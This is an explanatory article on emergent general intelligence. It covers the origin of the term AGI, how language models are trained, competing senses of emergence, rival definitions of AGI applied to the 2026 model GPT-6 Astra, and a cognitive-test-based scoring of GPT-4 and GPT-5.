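# Emergent general intelligence in machine learning: definitions, methods and the dispute over scaling

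## General intelligence, emergence and how models are trained

Emergent general intelligence is the idea that a machine can develop broad, human-like competence from training on a single general objective, such as predicting the next word of a text, without engineers designing its skills one by one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, an AI system with broad competence comparable to a human's. The term "emergence" is older and comes from physics and biology. AI researchers use it in at least three senses, and a system can show emergence in one sense but not in the others.

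### The term AGI

*Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 draft conference paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, contains the first known use of the term "artificial general intelligence". The paper is about the arms races that molecular manufacturing might set off. Gubrud used the term for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for people in almost any industrial or military operation. They had to be able to do work such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle, but did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

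The term arose again around 2002, apparently independently. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Its working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would annoy people because, as he put it in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), "narrow AI is also real AI". Narrow AI does one job, such as playing chess or translating. Goertzel emailed friends for a better title, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same thing. But its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly dismissive of systems like the chess computer Deep Blue, and philosophers used "strong AI" differently, in a debate about whether machines that behave as if they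 had minds really have them.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the term "artificial general intelligence" caught on among researchers who thought Deep Blue and similar projects had narrowed their field. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took the term as a put-down of everyone else, and points out that some of the supposedly narrow work, including game-playing, later helped the whole field advance. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists in machines or people, because different problems call for different abilities. Goertzel concedes that no real system will ever be totally general, but says some are more general than others.

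If generality comes in degrees, it should be distinguished from performance, which also does. The journalist George Musser illustrated the difference in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026). A pocket calculator is superhuman but extremely narrow, while the first large language models could barely construct an argument but could answer questions about nearly anything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, emphasizes breadth and concludes that AGI arrived with those early models. Someone who also requires expert or superhuman performance will disagree, though both may agree about what the models can do. Public announcements rarely make clear which standard is meant. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, named a definition or a test when they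 spoke of AGI in September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra.

A system's breadth and level of competence don't show how it acquired that competence. Engineers could in principle build a broad system by connecting ten thousand narrow programs, but people wouldn't call the result emergent. Understanding why they use the word for language models requires knowing what developers specify and what they leave to training.

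### How a language model learns

A neural network is a large mathematical formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes numbers as input, multiplies, adds and transforms them in layers, and outputs other numbers. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. A network's parameters are random before training. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that programmers specify only the network's structure and the procedure that adjusts the parameters, not facts such as "apples grow on trees".

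The procedure needs a score to improve, the loss. For a language model the raw material is text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss measures how improbable it made the token that actually came next:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{actual next token} \mid \text{tokens so far})$$

With natural logarithms, the loss is zero when the model gives the right token a probability of 1, about 0.69 when the probability is 0.5, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

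Gradient descent brings the average loss down. For each parameter, an algorithm called backpropagation works out how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. The training program then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \,\text{loss}$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, ∇ for the slopes that backpropagation computed, and η for the step size. The program repeats this process a very large number of times, each time with the next batch of text.

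Developers call this first and broadest stage pretraining, and its product a base model. Predicting the next word needs no hand labelling, because the text already contains that word. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues explain in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) that earlier methods depended on examples labelled by hand, and the cost of labelling put a practical limit on the amount of data. GPT-3 was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021).

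GPT-3 and most language models after it use the transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the standard 2017 version), and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. A final step converts the result into probabilities for the next token.

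The attention step is the work of several attention heads running side by side. For each token, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of the other tokens by multiplying them together, number by number, and adding up the products. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The output for the token is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight:

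$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d_k is the length of a key. Dividing the scores by the square root of d_k keeps them in a range where gradient descent still works well.

*Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) illustrates attention with the sentence "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired." In its example transformer, one head links "it" to "the animal" and another links "it" to "tired". That transformer processes the whole sentence at once. A model that generates text one token at a time masks everything to the right of each token, so "it" can draw on "the animal" but not on "tired". Other heads learn simpler patterns. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019) shows a head in GPT-2, the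 predecessor of GPT-3, that connects each word only to the word just before it. Heads learn these patterns through gradient descent, without anyone specifying them, because the patterns help to lower the loss.

After pretraining, a large enough model can also pick up a task from its input alone, which is called in-context learning. If the input contains three English words with their French translations, followed by a fourth English word, the model will probably continue with the French for the fourth. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that presented GPT-3, distinguishes zero-shot prompts, which contain only an instruction, from one-shot prompts, which include one worked example, and few-shot prompts, which typically include 10 to 100. The parameters do not change in any of these cases, so the model loses whatever it picked up once the examples leave its input.

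A base model only continues text, which is rarely what users want. Developers therefore usually train it further, and much of that training is reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, a procedure scores it, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The score may come from people's ratings or from a program that checks a sum or runs code. IEEE's overview *Artificial general intelligence* describes the method as a source of goal-directed behaviour and a way to align outputs with human preferences. Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning doesn't need text that already contains the right answer, only a way to recognise one. But developers choose which tasks to reward. If a laboratory has rewarded a model on thousands of programming problems, its skill at programming is no longer just a by-product of predicting text, which complicates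 any claim that the skill emerged.

### Three senses of emergence

In its loosest sense, emergence refers to anything that training produces without anyone building it in, or what Bommasani and colleagues call behaviour "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". They describe the recent history of AI as a growing range of things that emerge in this way. In the machine learning of the 1990s, the method for solving a task emerged from training. With deep learning, from about 2010, so did the features of an image or sentence that the method relies on. With GPT-3, so did in-context learning, which nobody had specifically trained for or expected. CSET observes that everything a neural network can do is emergent by this standard, so the term does little to distinguish one ability from another. In practice, researchers who use it this way usually mean an ability that nobody explicitly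 trained for, such as reasoning by analogy in a model trained to predict text.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) proposed a more specific definition, on which an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays close to chance as models grow, then rises well above it past some threshold, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) calls this the most used definition in the current literature. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) objects that it ignores what happens inside the network and gives the false impression that only unpredictable abilities emerge. If a laboratory had only ever trained very large models, they would have all the same abilities, but without smaller models to compare them with, no one could tell which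 abilities met the definition. The objection seems right to me as a point about explanation, but the definition is also useful in practice, because an ability to break into computer systems is harder to prepare for if last year's models showed no sign of it. There is a separate dispute over whether such jumps are real or partly a product of how researchers score the answers.

Complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts, uses a different criterion for emergence. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) say that a system shows emergence when it reorganises in a way that permits a new and usually shorter description, one that predicts what the system will do without the microscopic details. They give the example of fluid dynamics, which describes a fluid by a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, instead of the position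 and momentum of every molecule. On this view, emergence need not be sudden, and a sudden jump is not enough to show it. A computer program may do nothing useful until its last loop is in place and then work perfectly, which can be explained without the concept of emergence. To show emergence in a language model, researchers would have to find compact variables inside the model that account for its behaviour.

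The last two definitions both go back to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Wei and colleagues take from it the idea that a change in quantity can bring a change in kind. Krakauer and colleagues take "different" to refer to the new variables and rules that describe the larger system.

People who disagree about general intelligence tend to use "emergence" in different senses. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig, who announced in 2023 that AGI was already here, pointed to things that language models could do without direct training. People who study scaling, or who worry about dangerous surprises, usually mean abilities that appear unpredictably as models get larger. Krakauer and colleagues require internal reorganisation and find the evidence for it in language models incomplete. These positions are more compatible than they sound. In-context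 learning in GPT-3, for example, was certainly unplanned, but that does not establish whether it appeared suddenly or whether a compact mechanism lies behind it.

### The hypothesis and what would test it

The hypothesis of emergent general intelligence is that training on a sufficiently demanding general objective, with enough data, parameters and computation, produces broad competence, including at tasks the developers neither trained for nor foresaw. The case for it starts with the breadth of next-word prediction. People write about everything, so a network that encodes some arithmetic or geography will predict text about sums or places better than one that does not. Agüera y Arcas calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains much wider abilities in the process. In humans, however, other abilities can survive the loss of language. Musser notes that people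 who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning.

A single model that did well, without retraining, on tasks different in kind from its training data would be evidence for the hypothesis. Signs that it reused the same internal mechanisms across unrelated problems would strengthen the case. Evidence against the hypothesis would be a sharp drop in performance when familiar problems came in unfamiliar forms, or new skills that appeared only after developers had trained for them. High marks in human examinations are weaker evidence than they look because, as Mitchell argues in Scientific American, such tests cannot distinguish flexible ability from the repetition of training data. Companies seldom disclose that data, so outsiders often cannot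 check whether a model is repeating it.

Some researchers want economy as well as breadth. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, thinks that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason better. Krakauer and colleagues similarly argue that a calculator, which holds many efficient methods, is capable but not intelligent because it cannot adapt one method into another, whereas human intelligence does a great deal with a few reusable ideas. I would treat economy as a separate requirement, because a machine that needed most of the internet to reach human breadth would still have reached it. Its need for data would matter a good deal, though, wherever data are scarce, as they are in genuinely new situations.

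The same three authors raise a harder problem for the hypothesis. The more knowledge of the world language already contains, the weaker the claim that anything emerged, since training may simply have programmed the network with what people had worked out and written down. The resulting competence could still be very broad, but one would then expect it to be weaker on tasks that nobody has written about.

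## GPT-6 Astra and the competing definitions of AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." A few days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia had an obvious interest in the news. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more to come, as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Huang had made the same declaration earlier that year, citing the popularity of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has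 arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

Neither man named a test, and Brockman's other remarks were vaguer. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "this blurry thing" and said the model that crosses most people's threshold might be Astra, its predecessor or its successor. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that Brockman told reporters AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had once predicted. NDTV observed that OpenAI's written documentation contains no formal declaration of AGI.

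The main novelty in Astra was how well it used a computer. Earlier models mostly reached other software through connectors, code that developers had to write for each program, and many programs had none. Astra can operate ordinary software directly, much as a person does. OpenAI's examples include laying out a printed circuit board and drafting a tax return from a wage statement. Astra can therefore attempt many more tasks, but whether this makes it an AGI depends on the definition.

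### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Applying this definition takes a list of the work that counts, human results on the same work, and evidence that the system can do it largely unaided. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, has many scores but little of that other information. These are some of the scores, next to those of OpenAI's previous model and of Claude Fable 5.1, from its rival Anthropic:

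| Test | OpenAI's category | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Academic | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Computer use | 72.6% | 65.7% | not given |
| Agents' Last Exam | Computer use | 59.3% | 53.6% | not given |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Academic | 57.2% | not given | 65.0% |
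| AutomationBench | Professional | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |

Astra solved nearly all of the research-level mathematics problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. On AutomationBench, which tests the use of office software, it more than doubled its predecessor's score but still earned less than half of the marks. Its best scores are therefore a poor guide to how it would do at most jobs, even though we would expect a person who could do the mathematics to cope with office software too.

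The launch page gives no human results for AutomationBench either, so Astra's 41.4% could be better or worse than an office worker's score. OpenAI has a benchmark for economically valuable work, GDPval, but the launch materials left it out, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026). The charter does not exclude physical work such as nursing, cooking or construction, but none of the published tests covered it. Autonomy is partly a design choice, and OpenAI built Astra to wait for the user's answer before important decisions. The published evidence therefore does not settle whether Astra meets the charter's definition. If scores like these were enough, Claude Fable 5.1 would have a claim too, since it beat Astra on Humanity's Last Exam and on a broad index of model ability compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (65.7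 against 61.2).

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the definition itself. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), she argues that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that the charter ranks productivity above care or ethical judgement. In practice, when machines do a job cheaply, the price of that work tends to fall, so the work that counts as valuable shifts towards whatever machines still do badly. A system could therefore improve every year without getting closer to meeting the definition.

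### Reward across all computable environments

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a definition in 2007 that mentions neither people nor jobs. They called it universal intelligence. An agent is intelligent to the extent that it achieves goals across many environments, and its score is:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

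Here π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action from everything the agent has seen so far. Each μ is an environment, a program that receives actions and returns observations and rewards. E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the expected total reward for π in μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

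Suppose there were only two environments, A with a complexity of 2 bits and B with a complexity of 5. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. One agent expects a reward of 0.9 in A and 0.2 in B, and a second expects 0.5 in A and 1.0 in B:

$$\Upsilon_1 = \tfrac{0.9}{4} + \tfrac{0.2}{32} \approx 0.231 \qquad \Upsilon_2 = \tfrac{0.5}{4} + \tfrac{1.0}{32} \approx 0.156$$

The first agent scores higher because A is simpler, although the second has the higher average reward. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language where A took 5 bits and B took 2, the scores would be about 0.078 and 0.266, and the second agent would score higher. Changing the language changes complexities by at most a fixed number of bits, but even a few bits can reverse a ranking.

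Hutter had already described the agent that maximises this score, AIXI. At each step AIXI considers every program that could have produced its experience so far, gives the shorter ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. No computer can run AIXI, because some of the infinitely many candidate programs run for ever without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop. The same obstacle prevents a search from establishing the exact value of K in general. The search can show that K is at most some number, but it cannot always rule out every shorter program.

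Nobody can calculate the universal intelligence of Astra or any other agent. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed a related but practical test, the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which generates interactive environments automatically and suits agents of different speeds. The AGI Society lists it among the serious proposals, but OpenAI's launch results do not include it. The nearest published evidence is from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, where Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. But people designed those puzzles for other people to solve, so they are a tiny and unusual sample of all computable environments.

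### Levels of performance and breadth alone

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) replaced the single threshold with a grid. One axis separates narrow systems from general ones, and the other ranks performance against people. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches at least the median of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th percentile, and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A general system must reach a level on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, to qualify for it. Aguilera Briones (2026) explains in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the framework rated the leading language models of its day "Emerging" and treated "Competent AGI", which no public system had reached, as the closest match to what most earlier writers meant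 by AGI.

This standard is easier for Astra to meet than the charter's because it excludes physical tasks. It is still hard to apply, because the levels are percentiles among skilled people, while OpenAI mostly published the share of marks Astra earned. The difference hardly matters in mathematics, where few mathematicians could solve nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, so Astra belongs at "Expert" or above. To find its level on AutomationBench, someone would have to give the same tasks to experienced office staff. I find "Competent AGI" plausible only as a hypothesis, since a system with such uneven results can pass or fail depending on which tasks make up the range.

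Agüera y Arcas and Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI was already here. They based this on the range of topics, tasks, languages and kinds of input that models could handle, and on the models' ability to take instructions, without requiring any level of performance. They compared these models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that looks primitive today but that historians now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that the range of things one could ask such a model to do becomes open-ended. Models can now also use other software for tasks they do poorly, which extends their range further.

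Astra passes this standard easily, but so did models released more than three years before it. The standard therefore conflicts with Brockman's suggestion that AGI may date from Astra. The standard's weakness is that it sets no minimum for how well a system must do each task. A model that attempted every task and failed most of them would be broad in the same sense, but it would have little practical use.

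### Adaptation and science

Some researchers focus more on how a system comes to do new things than on what it can do. In a 2025 overview of the field, the AI researcher Michael Timothy Bennett defined intelligence in terms of adaptation and AGI as an "artificial scientist". He considers data and energy efficiency the main bottlenecks now. François Chollet's definition, the basis of the ARC tests, likewise concerns how efficiently a system acquires skills.

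Astra has contributed to science. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs of primes lie no more than 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and Astra then helped lower it to 186. Astra also improved a term, unchanged for over 80 years, in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes. Its results in other sciences were more modest. It scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science and 37.1% on the biology test GeneBench Pro.

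These results show that Astra can solve hard problems and help with parts of research, but not whether it could choose a worthwhile question, design and run the experiments, and change course when the data contradicted its hypothesis, all at a reasonable cost. Ben Goertzel, who has used the model in his own work, told Musser that it only did faster what he could have done himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. That is one user's impression, and the prime-number results are evidence against a strong version of it.

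Within days of the launch, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proposed proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. Outside mathematicians had not yet scrutinised it when the AGI Society wrote about it a week after the launch. The society warns against crediting one system with the work of several. An AI laboratory might come close to Bennett's artificial scientist before any single model does.

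In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, propose replacing the term AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". They define this as a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also learn useful things that people cannot do. They would judge such a system by how quickly it learns new tasks and how wide a range of tasks it can learn.

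Goldfeder and colleagues first argue that human intelligence is not general, because people are good at what evolution required of them and poor at much else. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player in history, loses to programs that are not especially difficult to write, so they consider him good at chess only by human standards. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, reply that the brain is general in the way a computer is, since it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these and can therefore handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true, but most of the other problems are patternless tables of inputs and outputs that nobody has any reason to learn. Failing at those seems a weak reason to deny that people are general in any useful sense.

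They also reject universal intelligence as unattainable, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. The theorem weights every problem equally, but Legg and Hutter's formula gives simple environments far more weight, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Their stronger objection is that a machine with finite resources cannot do well in an unlimited range of environments. A measure can still rank systems that fall far short of its ideal, but the more serious problem is that nobody can compute this ranking.

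There is some evidence of Astra's adaptability beyond ARC-AGI-3. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had spent much of the year writing detailed instructions to show its models how to work inside the company, and that some of these now made Astra perform worse because it could find better methods by itself. But OpenAI trained Astra specifically for professional settings, so its scores on professional tasks reflect both adaptation and practice. OpenAI's launch page does not report how much data, time or energy Astra would need to go from novice to better than any human in a field it had never seen. It is also unclear whether specialised systems do better, as Goldfeder and colleagues expect, because OpenAI compared Astra almost entirely with other general models. Their own definition has an unsolved problem too, because someone has to decide what counts as "anything important", just as someone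 has to decide what counts as "economically valuable".

### What nobody has tested

On 10 September the AGI Society, an association of researchers, published a comparison of Astra with the tests that people have proposed for general intelligence since 1950. The society concluded that no generally accepted empirical test exists. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had suggested sending a machine into an unfamiliar kitchen to make coffee, and the computer scientist Nils Nilsson had proposed giving machines the jobs that people do for pay. For Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. GPT-4.5 had passed such a test in 2025, and Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* remarked that the achievement barely made the news. The society also listed established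 tests of robots, self-driving cars and video-game play. OpenAI's launch results include nothing on robots or self-driving cars, and Astra has not been directly tested on other proposed dimensions of intelligence either.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot, though he did not report finding any himself. Such a failure would refute the claim that Astra matches people at everything, but not the claim that it meets the charter's definition, which says "most", or Agüera y Arcas's claim about breadth. Walsh also suspects that there can be no single test for AGI because the intelligence has to be general. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic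 of language models, answered Huang with a list of ten demanding tasks that he had drawn up earlier with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Johnson's point applies even to such lists. A high score proves strong performance on that test, but concluding that a system has a new category of intelligence requires a further argument.

### Whether the term is still useful

If one system can pass, fail or remain undecided depending on the definition of AGI, the term may no longer be worth using. Aguilera Briones develops this worry most systematically, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test one claim against six families of definition. The claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the family based on task performance supported it. Definitions based on a scheme of capabilities, a psychological profile or efficiency in learning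 did not. The economic definition gave no answer without evidence that machines were replacing workers, and the sixth position did not allow a yes-or-no answer. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and Astra's results may since have changed some of the answers. But Aguilera Briones predicts that better machines will not end the dispute, because "general intelligence" is partly a term of praise and people disagree about what deserves it.

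Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has replied to this kind of argument that, as on a long drive, vagueness about the destination matters only near the end. Someone leaving London for Edinburgh can set off north without knowing the street. The term AGI worked this way for decades. No definition counted the chess computer Deep Blue as AGI, and researchers who wanted broader systems could agree on the direction without agreeing on what would count as AGI.

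The reply defends past uses of the term well but the September 2026 announcements poorly, because by its own logic the exact address matters once the car is in the city. The analogy also assumes that everyone is driving to the same city. Breadth, economic output and speed of learning are different quantities, and a system can reach a high value of one many years before another. On Agüera y Arcas's view, AGI had arrived by 2023, while under a definition that requires physical work it may still be far off. "AGI" can still serve as a loose name for all of these goals, but anyone who announces that it has been achieved needs to say which definition they mean and which result meets it.

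Microsoft and OpenAI wrote the term AGI into a contract. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in 2019 to support OpenAI's work on AGI. Scientific American reported that, under a revised agreement of 28 October 2025, Microsoft kept special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, and an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft also obtained rights to models through 2032, including any built after AGI. The panel would have had to choose one definition and one threshold, which researchers had not managed to do, and a great deal of money would have depended on its decision.

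The companies later changed the agreement again and removed the trigger. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report of the Astra briefing in which a journalist asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer had contractual force and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler thinks "AGI" has become a marketing term, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently used almost the same words.

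## Scoring GPT-4 and GPT-5 on a human model of cognition

Most definitions of AGI don't specify which tasks a system has to do or how well it has to do them. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, answered both questions using the study of human intelligence. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and they score systems from 0% to 100% across ten kinds of ability. The 33 authors include the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the AI critic Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory behind the scoring scheme. The score excludes physical skills, and it also excludes economic value, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

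### Factor analysis and the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding how few hidden variables, called factors, could account for such correlations. In the simplest model, a person's score on test j depends on one general factor, g, and on something specific to that test:

$$x_j = \lambda_j\, g + e_j$$

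The loading λ_j measures how strongly the test is linked to g. If the scores are standardised and the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. A vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and an arithmetic test with a loading of 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. Two vocabulary tests, each with a loading of 0.8, should correlate at 0.64. If they correlate at 0.8 instead, they must share something besides g, and the analyst adds a factor for verbal knowledge.

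Raymond Cattell and John Horn used this kind of analysis to separate fluid reasoning, which people use on new problems, from the knowledge they build up through learning. John Carroll's large 1993 survey of factor-analytic studies arranged the abilities in three layers. McGrew later merged the two schemes into the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, with g at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning in the middle, and narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities and over 80 narrow ones in McGrew's version. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, nearly all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals had moved towards this model by the 2000s.

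### Ten domains and their tests

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total:

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to long documents | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0% | 7% |
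| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new experiences | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
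| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 originally scored 58% in total, later revised to 57%. Both models have a "jagged" profile, with very strong abilities next to very weak ones. Of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, 12 came from visual processing, auditory processing and the parts of working memory that involve images or several senses. GPT-4 had scored zero on all of these. Much of the apparent progress towards AGI therefore came from adding new kinds of input and output, though reasoning and mathematics contributed another 13 points.

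The scheme specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time. For induction, which is part of on-the-spot reasoning, Hendrycks and colleagues used Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and finds the missing piece. They used two private sets, each with a visual and a verbal version. For each version, a model earns 1% if it reaches the human median and 2% if it reaches the 90th percentile. GPT-5 earned 2% out of a possible 4%. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), a commentary by one of the paper's authors and a collaborator, reports that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on such puzzles when they received text descriptions instead of pictures. The models may therefore have more trouble seeing the shapes than reasoning about them.

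GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, which is worth 1%. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures this ability. The player has to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each choice, and the rule then changes without warning. A model passes if it makes fewer than 15 errors.

Under memory retrieval, a model can earn 4% for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that it presents as fact. To earn these points, it must hallucinate on fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of very specific factual questions, without searching the web. According to Khoja and Hiscott, GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% and earned nothing. Even a large improvement, to 6%, would have left its score unchanged.

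### Why memory storage scored zero

GPT-5 scored zero in only one domain, long-term memory storage. In one test, the model reads a 3,000-word story and answers questions about its plot and characters after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In others, it must reproduce a phone number or recall at least 90% of a list of words. The questions always come in a new session, and the model may not use outside tools.

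GPT-4 and GPT-5 could not pass because they lost what they had learned from their input when a new session began. Developers can work around this by putting a whole codebase or a long conversation history into the input, or by letting the model search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and do not count them as long-term memory. Long inputs take a lot of computation to process, can overload the model's attention, and do not scale to work that depends on weeks of accumulated experience. Search can also hide the model's unreliable recall of what it learned in training and its lack of any lasting record of what happened afterwards, because it compensates for both.

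Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary research and engineering to close every gap except memory, which they thought needed a breakthrough, perhaps comparable to the first reasoning models. Researchers are pursuing such a breakthrough with designs such as Hope, which keeps learning after training. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

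### What the average hides

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can mislead. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in memory storage would score 90% despite having a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each domain alongside the total.

The trouble comes from the arithmetic mean, which lets a strength make up for any weakness. Suppose there were only three domains, and one system scored 90, 90 and 0 while another scored 60 in each. Both have an arithmetic mean of 60. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and, for three domains, takes the cube root:

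$$\sqrt[3]{90 \times 90 \times 0} = 0 \qquad \sqrt[3]{60 \times 60 \times 60} = 60$$

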